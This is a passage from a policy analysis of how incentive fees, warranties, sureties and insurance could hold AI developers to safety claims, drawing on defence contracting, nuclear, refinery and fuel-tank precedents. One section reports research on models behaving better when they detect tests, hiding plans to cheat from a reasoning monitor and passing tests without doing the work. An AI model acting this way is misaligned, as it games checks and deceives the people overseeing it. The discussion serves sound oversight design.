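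This improvement is hard to interpret. The auditors looked only at Pentagon contracts both awarded and completed within five years, which leaves out the long, difficult programs. The contractor also helps negotiate the target, so a cost below target may mean good work or a generous target. In a separate review of Navy shipbuilding, GAO found one contract whose costs grew nearly 45 percent above target. A later GAO review found that the Pentagon had not assessed whether its fixed-price incentive contracts improved cost or schedule.

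An AI developer would also have a lot of influence over its target, because it knows its model best. A developer whose safeguard already blocks 99.5 percent of attacks could persuade the buyer to set the target at 99 percent, then collect the fee without improving the safeguard. A buyer could avoid this by having a laboratory test the safeguard before agreeing on a target.

A contractor can earn a fee for an early step and still fail to deliver the result, as happened under one Navy contract. The contractor earned $479,203 for holding an initial design review on time. It then proved unable to build the system, and the Navy agreed to end part of the contract after spending $98.5 million. Most of the available fee depended on later results, which the contractor didn't achieve, so the Navy wasted little on the fee. But if the whole fee had depended on early milestones, the contractor could have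 earned all of it without delivering the system. Similarly, an AI developer paid for hiring an auditor or finishing a safety case by a given date could keep the fee even if its safety claims later failed.

Contractors can also trade one goal for another. Representatives of one company told the auditors that they saw technical bonuses as a chance to "make up" what they had lost on cost. Another company was less interested in its schedule bonus, which was worth less than half of what it could earn for cost or technical performance. AI developers would probably also be less interested in a safety fee that is small compared with the reward for finishing sooner.

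### What the Pentagon got for its warranties

In the mid-1980s Congress began requiring warranties on weapons, expecting contractors to build more reliable ones if they had to pay for failures. The law covered any weapon system that cost more than $100,000 per unit or $10 million in total. The contractor had to promise that the weapon met its specifications, had no defects when delivered and would perform as required.

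GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996) found that the government was spending about $271 million a year on these warranties. On the eight contracts with figures for both price and claims, it had paid $94 million for the warranties and recovered $5 million.

Some of the warranties were overpriced. The Air Force paid $12 million for warranties on 72 F-15E fighters. Its program office found 260 possible defects, which cost about $3,000 each to fix, and the contractor accepted responsibility for 134 of them, worth $402,000. Even if the contractor had accepted all 260, the Air Force would have recovered only $780,000. The Army did better with 36 expired warranties on missiles and similar weapons, recovering $12.5 million of the $27.9 million it had paid.

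Payouts on the weapons warranties were low because soldiers and mechanics often didn't report defects. Their job was to get a tank or aircraft working again, and a claim meant filling in forms and keeping the broken part for inspection. They also swapped parts between machines, which could void the warranty. At the Army command responsible for tanks, a study of 21 contracts counted 537 claims out of a possible 8,567. Low payouts alone wouldn't prove that a warranty had failed, since there would also be few claims if the threat of repair bills had made contractors build excellent weapons.

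At that rate, a defect that costs $3,000 to repair costs the contractor less than $200 on average. This weakens its incentive, just as undetected failures weaken a bond. Most procurement officials told GAO that warranties didn't induce contractors to improve their products. Contractors estimated how often the weapon would fail, added the cost of repairs to the price and kept whatever they didn't spend.

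In principle, keeping the difference should still reward a contractor for building a better weapon. It didn't work well here because contractors profited just as much from failures that were never claimed as from failures they prevented. The government was also usually the only customer, so it couldn't share the cost of the risk with other buyers, and it was rich enough to bear the losses itself.

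The Pentagon could ask for an exemption when a warranty wasn't worth its price, but a senior official had to approve it and, for major weapons, notify Congress first. Officials requested only 21 exemptions in more than a decade. GAO records that Congress repealed the law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998.

The case for an AI safety warranty is stronger in some ways, because a developer can spread the cost over many customers and a computer can log a failure without anyone storing a broken part. But the hospital or bank that uses the model is busy, like the mechanic, and will often correct a bad answer and move on instead of making a claim. A warranty that pays when an outside laboratory finds a failure would depend much less on customers' claims. The buyer should also ask for a separate price for the warranty, so that it can see what it is paying for.

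### Cutting the fee after an accident

The Energy Department is tougher on the companies that run its nuclear laboratories. A standard contract clause, *970.5215-3 Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2009), makes the whole fee depend on compliance with the contract's rules on the environment, safety and health. Under the 2024 version, officials first work out the fee the contractor has earned for its performance, then decide separately whether a safety failure should reduce it.

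Putting the whole fee at risk avoids part of the problem with two tasks. If a laboratory gets $40 million for research and $2 million for safety, it can profit by neglecting safety to finish more research. If a serious accident can cost it the entire $42 million, its research fee also gives it a reason to work safely.

An accident tested the approach in February 2014, when a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, and released radiation. Workers had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The laboratory had been rushing to remove thousands of drums by a June deadline, so the visible work of shipping waste had competed with the less visible work of checking what was in each drum.

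The Energy Department cut the contractor's fee for that year by about $57 million, nearly 90 percent of what the contractor could have earned. That penalty was far larger than the one the Pentagon imposed on the Comanche's builders, but still much smaller than the damage. The repository stayed closed for almost three years, and the recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The penalty probably didn't solve the laboratory's problems. In 2017 the same contractor sent nuclear material by air, in breach of the shipping rules, and a new operator took over the following year. One laboratory is too small a sample to show whether fee cuts prevent accidents. But the case shows that a government will enforce a large cut when the failure is public and its cause is reasonably clear. The drum burst at a site the contractor didn't run, so it couldn't have hidden the failure. A leak inside its own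 buildings might have been easier to play down.

### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

Employers often reward workers for going without a recorded injury. Suppose a company promises each of its 100 workers $500 if nobody reports an injury in a year. If a worker sprains a wrist in December, reporting it would cost the group $50,000, so the worker has a reason to stay quiet. The company's recorded injury rate improves whether workers have fewer injuries or just report fewer.

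In a 2009 survey by Congress's auditors, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to undertreat workers so that injuries would look less serious. The survey didn't isolate the effect of bonuses, and employers have a well-established motive to hide injuries even without them, since a high injury rate can raise insurance costs and lose them contracts. In a 2012 review, the auditors found very little good research on safety bonuses. Two studies had looked for an effect on reporting and found none, although several experts believed that rewards for low injury rates discouraged workers from reporting injuries. The evidence that bonuses suppress reporting is therefore only suggestive.

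Even an honestly reported injury rate can fail to reflect the most important danger. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005, an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. Unlike slips and falls, explosions happen too rarely to track by counting, and preventing them takes different precautions.

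Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where 11 workers died in April 2010. The company still called 2010 its best year for safety, based on the rate and potential severity of its incidents, and paid its executives part of their safety bonuses. The payments followed the bonus formula, which averaged one disaster with thousands of ordinary working days. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

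A payment based on how often an AI model gives harmful answers could have the same flaw. A developer might cut the number of rude or inaccurate answers by half, earn a large bonus and leave the chance of a biological attack unchanged.

### How a safety score can improve by itself

AI developers can raise a score in ways a road builder can't, because an AI model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or sabotaging a task. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a set of tests. But the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and the experiments showed that this recognition itself made covert actions less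 likely.

Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests. A developer with a fee tied to the 0.4 percent would collect the full fee even if part of the gain came from the model behaving well because it detected signs of a test. This could happen without anyone cheating, and given Anthropic's warning about test recognition, newer models may have the same problem.

Training a model against a warning sign can also remove the sign without fixing the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to monitor another's written reasoning during programming tasks. The monitored model sometimes wrote out plans to cheat, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing the job. When the researchers penalized such plans during training, the model learned to keep cheating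 without writing down its intention, much as workers can learn not to report injuries. Paying developers a fee for keeping monitor alarms low would encourage them to train their models this way, and they would lose one of the best ways to notice that something is wrong.

A developer can also run many tests and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4, and the site let companies choose which results to publish. The version Meta promoted on the ranking was tuned for conversation and differed from the model it released to the public.

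Chatbot Arena measures how much people like a model's answers, so this isn't evidence that anyone has manipulated a safety score. But the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a safeguard must block 99 percent of 300 attacks to earn a fee, but on average it blocks only 97 percent. It will pass by luck about one time in 50. If the developer can take the test 27 times, with different attacks each time, and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 42 percent. A contract can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance and counting all of them.

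A company can also get a better result by choosing its tester. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

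That experiment strongly supports having a neutral body assign AI evaluators, as the proposal for AI risk bonds recommends. A developer that chooses its own auditor has more reason to look for a lenient one when a fee or bond depends on the findings.

### Which AI measures are worth paying for

A buyer can judge a measure of AI safety by asking who produces the number and whether the developer could improve it without making anyone safer. The table shows the answers for some measures that a contract might use.

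| Measure | Who would produce it? | Cheapest way to improve it | Closer to a road date or an injury report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent leaves its test environment | Logs that an outsider keeps | Contain the agent properly, or run fewer tests | Road date |
| Days taken to fix a flaw that an outsider found | The outsider, who tests the repair | Fix the flaw, perhaps too narrowly | Road date |
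| Share of new attacks that a safeguard blocks | A laboratory that hides its identity | Improve the safeguard, or refuse more harmless requests | Mostly a road date |
| Score on a published safety benchmark | Anyone, using known questions | Train on similar questions | In between |
| Bad behavior in the developer's own tests | The developer | Run easier tests, or train the model to recognize them | Injury report |
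| Number of incidents or monitor alarms | The developer | Look less hard | Injury report |

Developers could game even the better measures. A safeguard that refuses every question about biology would block all the attacks but be useless to a medical researcher, so the laboratory should also count how many harmless requests the safeguard refuses. A developer paid to keep agents inside a test environment could run fewer risky tests, and might then learn less about its models. The contract could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of tests.

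The measures at the bottom of the table are valuable as information, and a buyer should ask for them without attaching a bonus. A larger fee cut for concealed incidents, like the higher charge for hidden failures under a bond, is more promising than paying the developer for each incident it reports. A developer paid per report could file hundreds of trivial ones, while the fee cut doesn't reward either a large or a small number of reports.

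Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer give measurable tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another on fixed pay, so that the unmeasured work isn't neglected. For AI, the buyer could tie a fee to the safeguard's block rate and pay a fixed price for a separate team to investigate strange results. The developer might still move its best engineers to the work that earns a bonus. To prevent that, the contract would have to name the investigators and require the buyer's consent to reassign them.

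## Will insurers and sureties watch the developer?

A buyer can name the investigators in a contract, but someone still has to check that they do the work. Several of the proposals leave such checks to a private guarantor, a surety or an insurer, that would inspect developers and turn away the dangerous ones. Unlike most auditors, a guarantor has its own money at stake. But it will inspect developers only if doing so saves it more than it costs, and inspection achieves little if the guarantor can't tell good safety work from bad.

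### How a surety vets a builder

A surety treats a bond much as a bank treats a loan. It asks the builder for several years of accounts, which an outside accountant has usually reviewed or audited. It looks for cash and assets the builder could quickly turn into cash, because a builder that runs out of money halfway through a job can't pay its subcontractors. It also calls past clients, suppliers and the builder's bank, and asks whether the builder has finished work of this size and type before, because a firm that has only built $5 million schools is risky to back on a $50 million hospital.

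The builder then gives the surety a list of its unfinished jobs, with the price, the cost so far and the expected cost of finishing each one. The surety may find from it that the builder is losing money on a job it thought was profitable, or has taken on more work than its staff can manage. The surety limits the size of any one job and the total unfinished work, and revises those limits when it receives new accounts.

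Finally, the builder signs an indemnity agreement, promising to repay whatever the surety pays out, plus the surety's legal costs. The owners of a small firm usually have to sign personally, often along with their spouses, so they can lose their homes if the firm defaults. A large public company normally signs only for itself.

This right to be repaid gives a surety different incentives from an insurer. An insurer expects some customers to have accidents and sets its premiums to cover them, so it wants to know how likely accidents are. A surety tries to bond only firms that it expects not to default, but it can tolerate a default if the firm is able to repay it. In construction this makes little difference, because builders often default when they run out of money, which a surety can partly foresee from their accounts. But a developer with $50 billion in the bank can have a safeguard that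 fails against a new method of attack, and a surety could not foresee that from the developer's accounts.

### Why a rich developer gets less scrutiny

Suppose a surety guarantees $1 billion on a safety claim that has a 5 percent chance of failing. The developer is so rich that there is only one chance in 1,000 that it couldn't repay. The surety's expected loss is

5% × 0.1% × $1 billion = $50,000.

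If a technical inspection led the developer to cut the chance of failure to 1 percent, the surety would save $40,000, less than it costs to hire one good engineer for a year. An insurer covering the same $1 billion, with no right to be repaid, would save $40 million.

A surety therefore has little reason to look beyond a rich developer's accounts. It would watch a poorer one more closely. For the developer with $600 million in the earlier example, the same improvement would save the surety $16 million.

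The bond can still work without the surety's scrutiny, because the rich developer loses $1 billion if its claim fails. But a surety's willingness to bond Google is not evidence that Google's models are safe.

A regulator could require the executives who approve a release to guarantee part of the bond personally, as small builders do. An executive with $20 million at stake would have a strong reason to ask how the testers reached their conclusions. Sureties probably wouldn't require personal guarantees themselves, since a rival surety would issue the bond without them.

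### When insurance makes firms safer

An insurer has more reason than a surety to inspect the developer, but insurance also takes the loss away from the developer. Trout's framework for deciding which effect is stronger starts with the firm's incentives before it buys cover. If the firm already had to pay for all the harm it caused and judged the risk correctly, insurance could only make it less careful. Insurance can reduce harm overall only if the firm's incentives were already distorted and the insurer can correct the distortion.

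The best-known distortion is that a firm may be judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the damages it owes, but Trout thinks this matters less for the richest AI developers. He thinks Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon could very likely pay a $20 billion judgment. He puts more weight on overconfidence, competition and the fact that rivals share in the benefits of a developer's safety work.

Overconfidence is probably the easiest of these for an insurer to correct. Suppose a founder puts the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster at one in 1,000, while an insurer puts it at one in 100. Without insurance, the founder sees an expected loss of $2 million a year. The insurer would charge at least $20 million a year, so the founder has to act as if the insurer's estimate were right. Trout suspects that the developer willing to move fastest is also likely to underestimate the danger most.

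A different problem is that safety research can benefit all developers without being worth the price to any one of them. Suppose a $50 million project would save each of five developers $20 million in accidents. None of them would pay for it alone, but a company that insured all five could save up to $100 million. Trout compares this to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighborhood and so gains when one house becomes less likely to set fire to the next. An AI accident could also hurt the reputations of careful developers, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the whole nuclear industry.

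These distortions are strongest when the victims are outsiders, who have no business to take elsewhere.

In Trout's framework, whether an insurer corrects the distortions depends on four things. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the developers of the most capable models.

| Factor | Favors prevention | Favors moral hazard | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Rare, very large losses with a clear cause | Small, frequent losses, or harm that appears decades later | Rare and very large, but fast-changing and sometimes hard to trace |
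| Policyholder | A few large companies that keep good records | Many small customers | A few large companies |
| Insurer | A specialist, especially one that its customers own | A general insurer, or a public fund that charges everyone alike | Mostly general insurers, with some new specialists |
| Market | One insurer, or very few | Many insurers competing on price | Several insurers, with little cover for catastrophes |

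Insurers have more reason to inspect a developer when the policy is large, because an inspection costs about the same whatever the policy's size. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Competition weakens the incentive to inspect, because an insurer can't easily keep what it learns to itself. If it spends $5 million finding out which safeguards work, a rival can copy its findings and charge less.

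Trout takes this last objection from Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* is one of the main skeptical accounts. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that a deductible is the absence of insurance, since the firm keeps that part of the loss itself, so an insurer deserves no credit for the care that a deductible encourages. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behavior a good deal. But he reports that Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses effectively, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

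### Nuclear plants and fuel tanks

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers the country's nuclear plants, is the best example of an insurer that inspects. It has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff who visit the plants regularly. They give each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its premium. According to Trout, these ratings tend to agree with the government regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. This agreement is good evidence that the insurer can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

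Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well when they had very little data. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government report had put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 government review of actual incidents came out closer to the insurers' figure. But insurers charge extra when they are unsure, so part of their higher estimate of the risk may have been a safety margin rather than better knowledge.

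It's harder to say how much safer the insurers' inspections made the plants. Trout points out that critical safety incidents have fallen by more than 90 percent and gives insurers a good part of the credit. But the federal regulator and the industry's own safety body also inspected the same plants, and there was no comparable group of uninsured plants.

Fuel tanks are a better comparison. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring gas stations to show that they could pay for leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund to pay for cleanups. A station typically paid its state's fund about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting, and a tax on fuel covered most of the cost.

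By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made stations buy private insurance from July 1995. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference to study 14 years of leaks, with records of about 236,000 tanks.

The private insurers charged according to risk. At one large insurer, the basic premium ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank saved a station more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value, and cost only about $3,000 more. In 1997 another insurer refused to cover a typical 1975 system of bare steel tanks.

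After the change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 percent in Michigan relative to the other two states. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners had closed or replaced old tanks before they could leak. They also faced a 1998 federal deadline for upgrading old tanks, but it applied in all three states.

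Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that stations were just reporting fewer of their leaks, even though a reported leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent. Michigan inspected 30 to 40 percent of its tanks each year, an owner who hid a leak could owe $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked the soil whenever a station removed a tank.

This is the strongest evidence that private insurance can reduce accidents, but it compares insurers that charged by risk with a public fund that charged everyone the same. It doesn't show that insured stations were more careful than they would have been without insurance. In a companion study that comes closer to that question, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) conclude that insurance can produce the right amount of care even where fines for leaks and mandatory safety rules don't. Small firms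 escaped the fines by going bankrupt, and firms ignored the rules.

Insurers could also price coverage for tanks without much expertise, because a tank's age and material predict leaks well and both are on file. AI has no equivalent of a tank's double wall, which an outsider can verify in an afternoon and which almost eliminates the main cause of failure. The closest equivalent may be a test environment with no physical connection to the internet. An insurer could check for one and charge developers that have it much less.

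### Cyber insurance and directors' insurance

Cyber insurers had to judge something much more like AI safety, and they mostly used questionnaires. A company would state whether it encrypted its data or required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a truthful "yes" can hide a serious weakness, such as good encryption set up badly or a few old accounts without the second check. Then, in 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose so sharply that insurers doubled or tripled many companies' premiums.

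Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 largely on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. That is plausible for those years, and losses later returned to normal. But Schwarcz and Wolff say the surge in ransomware began in 2019, before the pandemic sent employees home.

Trout's better answer is that insurers have since begun scanning customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly through the cloud companies that host them, rather than relying only on a yearly form. They also agree on some safeguards to require of every customer, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with making that safeguard standard. Continuous monitoring has worked in car insurance. Trout cites a study in which American drivers who let their insurer track their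 driving became 30 percent safer, though they were already safer than average.

Both accounts of cyber insurance may be right about different periods. For about two decades insurers learned little from the questions they asked, but they have more recently begun to check. Allen, who wants insurers to play a large part in AI, still concludes that cyber insurance succeeded commercially without becoming an effective private regulator. The disagreement is hard to settle because the evidence mostly describes what insurers do. A comparison like the one between Michigan and its neighbors would be far more convincing.

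Directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, is an even less encouraging example. Trout cites *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, in which Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that these insurers didn't monitor how a company was run after selling it a policy, and did little to limit misconduct.

An AI developer's safety culture, like good management in general, is hard to see from outside. Company leaders choose the insurer that would supervise them, and they have no reason to pick an intrusive one. AI executives buying cover would be in the same position.

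### What insurers are doing about AI in 2026

Most large insurers have responded to AI by preparing to stop covering it. Allen reports for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that by September 2026 more than 60 American insurers had asked state regulators that year for permission to exclude AI from business policies. Regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse to pay merely because the person suing had mentioned AI.

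Not all insurers have used these exclusions. AIG got permission to use them but said it had no current plans to do so. Many existing policies still cover AI because nobody thought to exclude it. That could change quickly as companies renew their policies. The organization that writes standard policy language confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

Allen worries that companies will stop adopting AI if they can't insure it. Excluding AI from insurance has mixed effects on safety. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect AI systems. But the exclusion also removes moral hazard, because a company without cover bears its own losses. This may make a rich developer more careful, while a small company that uses AI may be unable to pay the people it harms.

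A few insurers have moved the other way and sell cover specifically for AI. What they check varies a great deal:

- Munich Re evaluates the system itself before it guarantees an error rate.
- Underwriters at Beazley ask a set list of questions about how a company governs its use of AI.
- AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Allen explains that an insurer can verify much more when the customer controls the model.

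Munich Re's method comes closest to what a safety claim needs. Beazley's questions could end up like the cyber questionnaires unless someone checks the answers. Armilla, another specialist, wants insurers to use evidence from tests and audits. *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026), on the company's website, presents this as a way to turn AI safety into an enforceable financial incentive. Armilla sells this kind of insurance, so it would gain if governments agreed.

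Most insurers don't yet collect such evidence. Allen quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market. The survey's organizers noted that underwriters gather little data on how customers use AI and that many answers reflected opinion more than data.

Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more hopeful and expect the market to supply AI cover, as it eventually did for other new kinds of liability. Abraham is also skeptical of regulation by insurance. The two views are consistent because insurers may well learn to sell profitable AI policies without learning to make AI safer, as most cyber insurers did for years.

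Insurers also have no reason to watch the developer if nobody would owe money after an accident. In 2025 the Institute for Law & AI published comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. The commenters, who spoke for themselves and not the Institute, criticized the draft for suggesting that insurance without liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause. That is a sound objection to requiring insurance while leaving liability unclear. A bond on a safety claim avoids the problem because the bond itself creates the duty to pay.

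### Who could judge a frontier model?

A guarantor needs access to the model and the ability to understand it. Insurers mostly lack access at present. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers had no good way to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Allen. Developers were restricting access to some of them, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and models were scoring so well on public tests that insurers could no longer use the results to tell them apart. As a result, Gallagher Re said, insurers "price uncertainty rather than risk."

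An insurer could refuse to cover any developer that didn't allow inspections. That threat works in nuclear power because plants must carry insurance and one pool has a monopoly on some of it. An AI developer can go without insurance or find an insurer that asks for less access. So a guarantor will probably get real access only if the law requires the developer to have a guarantee and every guarantor to carry out a minimum level of inspection.

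Finding people with the skill to assess a developer is the harder problem, because almost everyone who understands frontier models well works for a developer or for one of a few outside evaluators. An insurer could hire an evaluator such as METR. This would clearly improve on the usual arrangement in one way, because the evaluator would answer to a company that loses money if the report is too generous. But much of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic was ambiguous, and it would have been just as ambiguous if an insurer had paid for the review.

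An insurer might also hesitate to help with safety because, as Trout notes, courts can hold it liable when it takes on serious safety work for a customer and does it badly. If an AI escaped, an insurer that had approved the developer's containment plan could face lawsuits from the victims as well as claims under its policy.

Narrower claims are much easier to check. Trout observes that anyone with access can cheaply test a working AI model by attacking it, which nobody can safely do to a nuclear plant. An insurer could therefore pay a laboratory to measure a safeguard's block rate every month and raise the premium if the rate fell. It could also hire security engineers to try to break out of a developer's test environment, which is ordinary work for them. After the attack on Hugging Face, an insurer that covered escapes would want to hire them.

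No guarantor today has both the access and the skill to judge whether a developer's most advanced model has dangerous aims of its own. Several could judge whether a particular filter works or a particular sandbox is secure, if the developer let them run tests. A specialist insurer that covered all the leading developers for years might eventually do better, as the nuclear pool did. But the pool's engineers inspect a technology that changes slowly, whereas an AI inspector's knowledge might be out of date within months.

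### Insuring with a company you own

A developer that dislikes outside inspectors can buy its policy from a captive, an insurer that it owns. Trout would not let captives satisfy any insurance mandate. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their cyber and online liability, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them, according to Allen. The fuel-tank rules similarly let large oil companies insure themselves if they pass a strict financial test.

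A captive doesn't create moral hazard. Suppose Google's captive sells Google a $2 billion policy and a disaster uses up the whole amount. The captive pays the victims, but Google's shareholders lose $2 billion, just as they would with no policy, so Google has as much reason to be careful.

But a captive adds no independent judgment. If Google's managers are overconfident, the captive's managers will probably share their view, or will follow instructions if they don't. A captive that insures only one company also has no reason to pay for research that would help rivals. Allen calls this arrangement "a balance sheet partition", and Trout expects that allowing it would waste most of the benefit of compulsory insurance. He is right if the purpose of that insurance is to have someone other than the developer decide what is too dangerous.

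Captives often pass part of their risk to outside reinsurers, which restores some scrutiny. If Google's captive kept $500 million of the $2 billion policy and reinsured the rest, the reinsurers would have $1.5 billion at stake and a good reason to ask questions. But Google would have less of its own money at risk, so the reinsurers' scrutiny would have to make up for Google's weaker incentive to be careful.

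If the purpose is only to have money ready, a captive insurer might be acceptable under strict conditions. The regulator would have to require it to hold safe assets and forbid it from lending them back to its parent, or the money could be lost if the developer failed. Someone outside the group would also have to decide when the captive pays, because its managers would otherwise be deciding a claim against their own employer.

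A rich developer's performance bond is much like a captive insurer, since the developer bears the loss and the surety has little reason to inspect its work. For such a developer, who runs the test that triggers payment matters more than which company signs the guarantee. A regulator could accept a bond from any sound surety, or even money held in a well-supervised captive, as long as the regulator chose the testing laboratory.

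## How large a sum could be guaranteed

A guarantee is worth no more than the guarantor can pay, whether the guarantor is a surety, a captive insurer or the developer itself. That limit isn't much of a constraint on the $1 billion bond in the earlier examples. It matters much more at $10 billion, and no private guarantor could cover a $1 trillion disaster.

### How much a surety can promise

Bonding capacity, the largest sum that sureties will guarantee, depends first on a surety's capital, meaning what it would have left after paying its debts. If a surety with $2 billion of capital guaranteed $1 billion for one client, a single default could cost it half of that capital. The Treasury therefore lets the sureties it approves for federal work carry no more than 10 percent of their capital on any one bond, which would be $200 million for this surety (Federal Register, 2022). The Treasury publishes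 each approved company's limit in a yearly list (U.S. Treasury, 2026).

A surety can sign a bigger bond if other companies take the excess. They can join it as co-sureties, each responsible for a stated share, or they can act as reinsurers, which accept part of the fee in return for bearing part of the loss. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Acceptability of corporate sureties* (2026) lets officials accept a bond above the surety's limit only on conditions of this kind. The sureties and reinsurers behind a bond therefore need, between them,

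combined capital ≥ 10 × size of the bond.

A $1 billion bond requires $10 billion of capital, which could come from five companies with $2 billion each. A $10 billion bond would require 50 companies of that size, and a $1 trillion bond would require 5,000. The U.S. Treasury's *Surety Companies Doing Business With the United States* (2024) widened the range of reinsurers that sureties may use. That should make it easier to provide a $1 billion bond and perhaps a $10 billion bond, but not a $1 trillion bond.

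The 10 percent rule limits each bond but not the total, which makes sense when clients fail one at a time, as builders usually do. AI developers might instead fail together. If a surety put 10 percent of its capital behind each of five developers and one new attack defeated all five safeguards, the surety would owe half its capital within days. Rich developers would repay the surety, but only after it had paid the claims. A prudent surety would treat all its AI bonds as a single risk, so the market could guarantee much less than the sum of the individual limits.

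Insurers have the same problem. As Allen points out, thousands of businesses may rely on one model, so a single flaw could bring thousands of claims at once. Reinsurance works by spreading losses that happen separately, and these would all happen together.

### Why sureties want an end date

A builder's obligation ends when the building is finished and any guarantee period has passed. A developer's promise about a model has no natural end, because customers may use the model for years and a thief may keep a stolen copy indefinitely. If a safety claim has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at some point is

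1 − 0.99^*n*

over *n* years, which is about 10 percent after ten years and 26 percent after thirty. The surety would also have to predict the developer's finances over all that time, since it relies on the developer to repay it.

The yearly risk might not stay at 1 percent either. Anthropic has told investors in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A surety that signed a ten-year bond would be relying on tests that the developer says may get worse.

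Sureties would therefore prefer a one-year bond that they could decline to renew. But a surety is most likely to decline when it hears bad news about the developer, so the guarantee could end just before the public needed it. A regulator could require a developer whose bond is expiring to replace it or deposit the same sum in cash, and make the old surety pay if the developer did neither. That would keep the guarantee in place, though sureties would charge more for it.

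Catastrophe bonds have fixed terms, so their investors avoid open-ended promises. But the whole catastrophe bond market is worth tens of billions of dollars, nearly all of it for natural disasters, and Reti and Weil's first AI bonds would provide only $350 million to $500 million.

### What the developers' own insurance covers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is the prospectus for its public share sale. According to Nolan, its risk section says that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic also doubts whether insurers have the necessary expertise.

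Anthropic says its existing insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger in a prospectus, since shareholders can sue over risks they weren't told about. Such warnings are therefore weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, but they are better evidence about the insurance, because Anthropic has tried to buy it.

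Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement supports the warning. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not fully pay for it. The settlement is tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic.

Sellers also reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. A surety that pays out on a bond depends on the developer to repay it. If a disaster or a wave of lawsuits triggered both the indemnities and the bond, the surety would compete for the developer's money with creditors whose claims were unlimited. It might insist on collateral for that reason alone.

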